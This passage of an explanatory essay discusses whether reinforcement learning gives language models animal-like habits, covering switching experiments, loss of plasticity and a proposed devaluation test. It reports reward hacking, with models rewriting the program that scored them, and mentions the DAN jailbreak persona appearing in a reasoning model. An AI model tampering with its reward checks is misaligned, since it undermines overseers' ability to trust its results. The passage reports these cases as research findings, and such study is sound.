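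Whether a run learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success with the hammer. As with the policy gradient, a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. Before training, the researchers calculated the expected number of groups with a success for each run. One run in ten learned to switch when that number was about 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

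This explains why making more attempts at each problem didn't help. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the model made four attempts per problem, but only one of ten did when it made 256. At 256 attempts per problem, the total covered only 400 problems. If the lock has changed in 5% of them, the hammer can succeed in only about 20, however often the model tries. When the researchers showed the model the same 400 problems eight times, all ten runs learned to switch.

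More training also helped runs that had seemed unable to learn to switch. When the hammer appeared in one of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times the original amount of training. The extra practice gave the model more chances to discover the alternative, whereas the theory that overtraining creates habits predicts that practice makes a familiar action harder to give up. The comparison isn't exact, because the longer training still included games that rewarded switching, and the models were tiny and trained only on this game.

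The experiment changed whether an action worked, so it is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation. The reward stayed the same, and nobody tested whether the models would keep using the key after opening the chest became worthless.

Larger models also show signs of narrowing. Jang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yue and colleagues that models trained by reinforcement learning answer more accurately but cover a narrower range of knowledge. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models and 175 people choose which of six potions to brew. The people gradually explored different potions, even though they didn't know they would be tested on all the recipes. Most of the models either kept brewing a potion they had already mastered or performed poorly. This looks like a habit, but each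 repetition still brought success. The researchers also didn't compare the models before and after reinforcement learning, so another part of training could be the cause.

### Strategies that spread

Reinforcement learning can also spread a strategy to situations in which it was never rewarded. In the chest game, when a model learned to switch during a training run, it usually did so for all nine combinations of obstacle and tool in the test. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

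A less welcome example is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that allowed reward hacking. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the program that calculated their reward. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models also spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality.

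The spread of these behaviours to new situations is a reason to doubt that they are habits in the animal sense. A habit depends on its cue, so it should be weaker in an unfamiliar situation. A model that tampers with a new scoring program may be using a general strategy for getting rewards, which would be goal-directed. Researchers would have to make the reward worthless and see whether the tampering stops to decide between these explanations.

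### Resistance to further training

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Schulz and Scheuber describe a study by Nikishin and colleagues in which agents that learned by trial and error relied too heavily on their earliest experiences. These agents later learned the rest of the task worse than identical agents trained normally.

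Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when needed, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Nikishin's agents had lost an ability. A habit is a disposition, because someone who reaches for the sugar out of habit can still leave it alone. If a heavily pretrained language model proves hard to fine-tune, we would therefore need to know whether it learns everything more slowly or whether only particular responses are hard to change.

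One test is to teach the model an unrelated task. If it learns that task just as slowly, the problem is general. Another copy of the model should receive the same number of training steps on neutral material, because the training procedure itself can cause the difference.

An agent's experience can also affect its later learning in more specific ways. An earlier experiment by Schulz and Scheuber's group used 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, a difference that the number of repetitions or rewards cannot explain.

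### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that would test directly for habits in an agent, a language model that acts over several steps and receives the results of its actions. Earlier research suggests this test is worthwhile, because GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task that required knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes.

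For example, the agent might learn to answer a green signal with one command, which earns gold tokens, and a blue signal with another, which earns silver tokens. One copy of the agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes the gold tokens worthless and shows both copies the signals again, without telling them what their commands earn. A goal-directed agent should stop giving the command that earned gold tokens.

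If it doesn't stop, there are at least two possible reasons. The agent may have a strong habit, or it may have only a weak record of which command earns which token, like the patients in Gillan's experiment. Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions from these two accounts:

| Account | Which copies keep working for gold? | Does the agent know what each command earns? | What happens when the experimenter silences the pathway from signal to command? |
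|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Both | Poorly | It keeps working for gold |
| Excess habit | Only the copy with long training | Yes | It stops working for gold |

Silencing means blocking the part of the network that links the signal directly to the command. Researchers can do this only if they can separate that part from whatever represents the outcomes. Shared weights could make the separation difficult, and other components might compensate for the loss, as they did when researchers removed attention heads from a model processing sentences about Mary and John.

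Schulz and Scheuber suggest devaluing the outcome either by telling the agent that it is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. In the second case, training that compares each reward with the group average would teach the agent nothing, so it would keep working for gold without having learned that gold was worthless. If silver still earned a reward in response to the same signal, training would weaken the gold command directly, which would also spoil the test. It might be better to let the agent choose between gold and silver tokens without using the trained commands, much as a rat eats its fill of pellets away from the lever.

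### Explanations that the test must exclude

Unlike a rat, a language model might show habit-like behaviour because its training text describes habits, including experiments in which overtrained animals keep pressing a lever. An agent might keep working for gold after long training because that is what usually happens in such accounts. Schulz and Scheuber call this extrapolation from text.

One of two checks that Schulz and Scheuber propose is to describe the experiment to language models from other developers and ask them to predict the result. If the models predict it correctly, the result can't distinguish a habit from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction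 and size of both changes.

The other check uses a "told copy", which is the agent as it was before training, with the training history in its context. If this copy also keeps working for gold, reading about the training has the same effect as the training. If it stops, the training produced something that the description didn't. This conclusion holds only if the copy has shown in a separate task that it can use such a description, because a small model might not understand it.

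Another possible explanation is that reward strengthens a persona, a character that the model learned from text, such as a stubborn or very obedient worker. That character may then carry on regardless of what the tokens are worth. In a similar case, researchers rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect advice, and characters such as DAN then appeared more often in its written reasoning. Users had invented DAN to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. To test this explanation, researchers could tell a copy of the model that had not had the reward training to play the character, or remove the internal feature that represents the character from the trained agent. They could also repeat the experiment with a model that has never trained on language and so has no characters to draw on.

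Long training may also damage the agent. The excess-habit account predicts a difference between brief and long training, so this damage could be mistaken for a habit. A test for habit should therefore check that the agent's other abilities are intact and that a copy trained for just as long on neutral material does not show the same persistence.

The silencing experiment avoids the problem of extrapolation because the agent receives the same text before and after the silencing. Any change in its behaviour must come from the change in its network. But removing a pathway that supports a persona could have the same effect as removing one that supports a habit, so the persona explanation still needs its own test.

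Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation. Related research designs habits into agents. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) combines habitual and goal-directed control to simulate people's daily behaviour in 3D environments. Such a habit can make an agent's behaviour more lifelike, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would have produced one.
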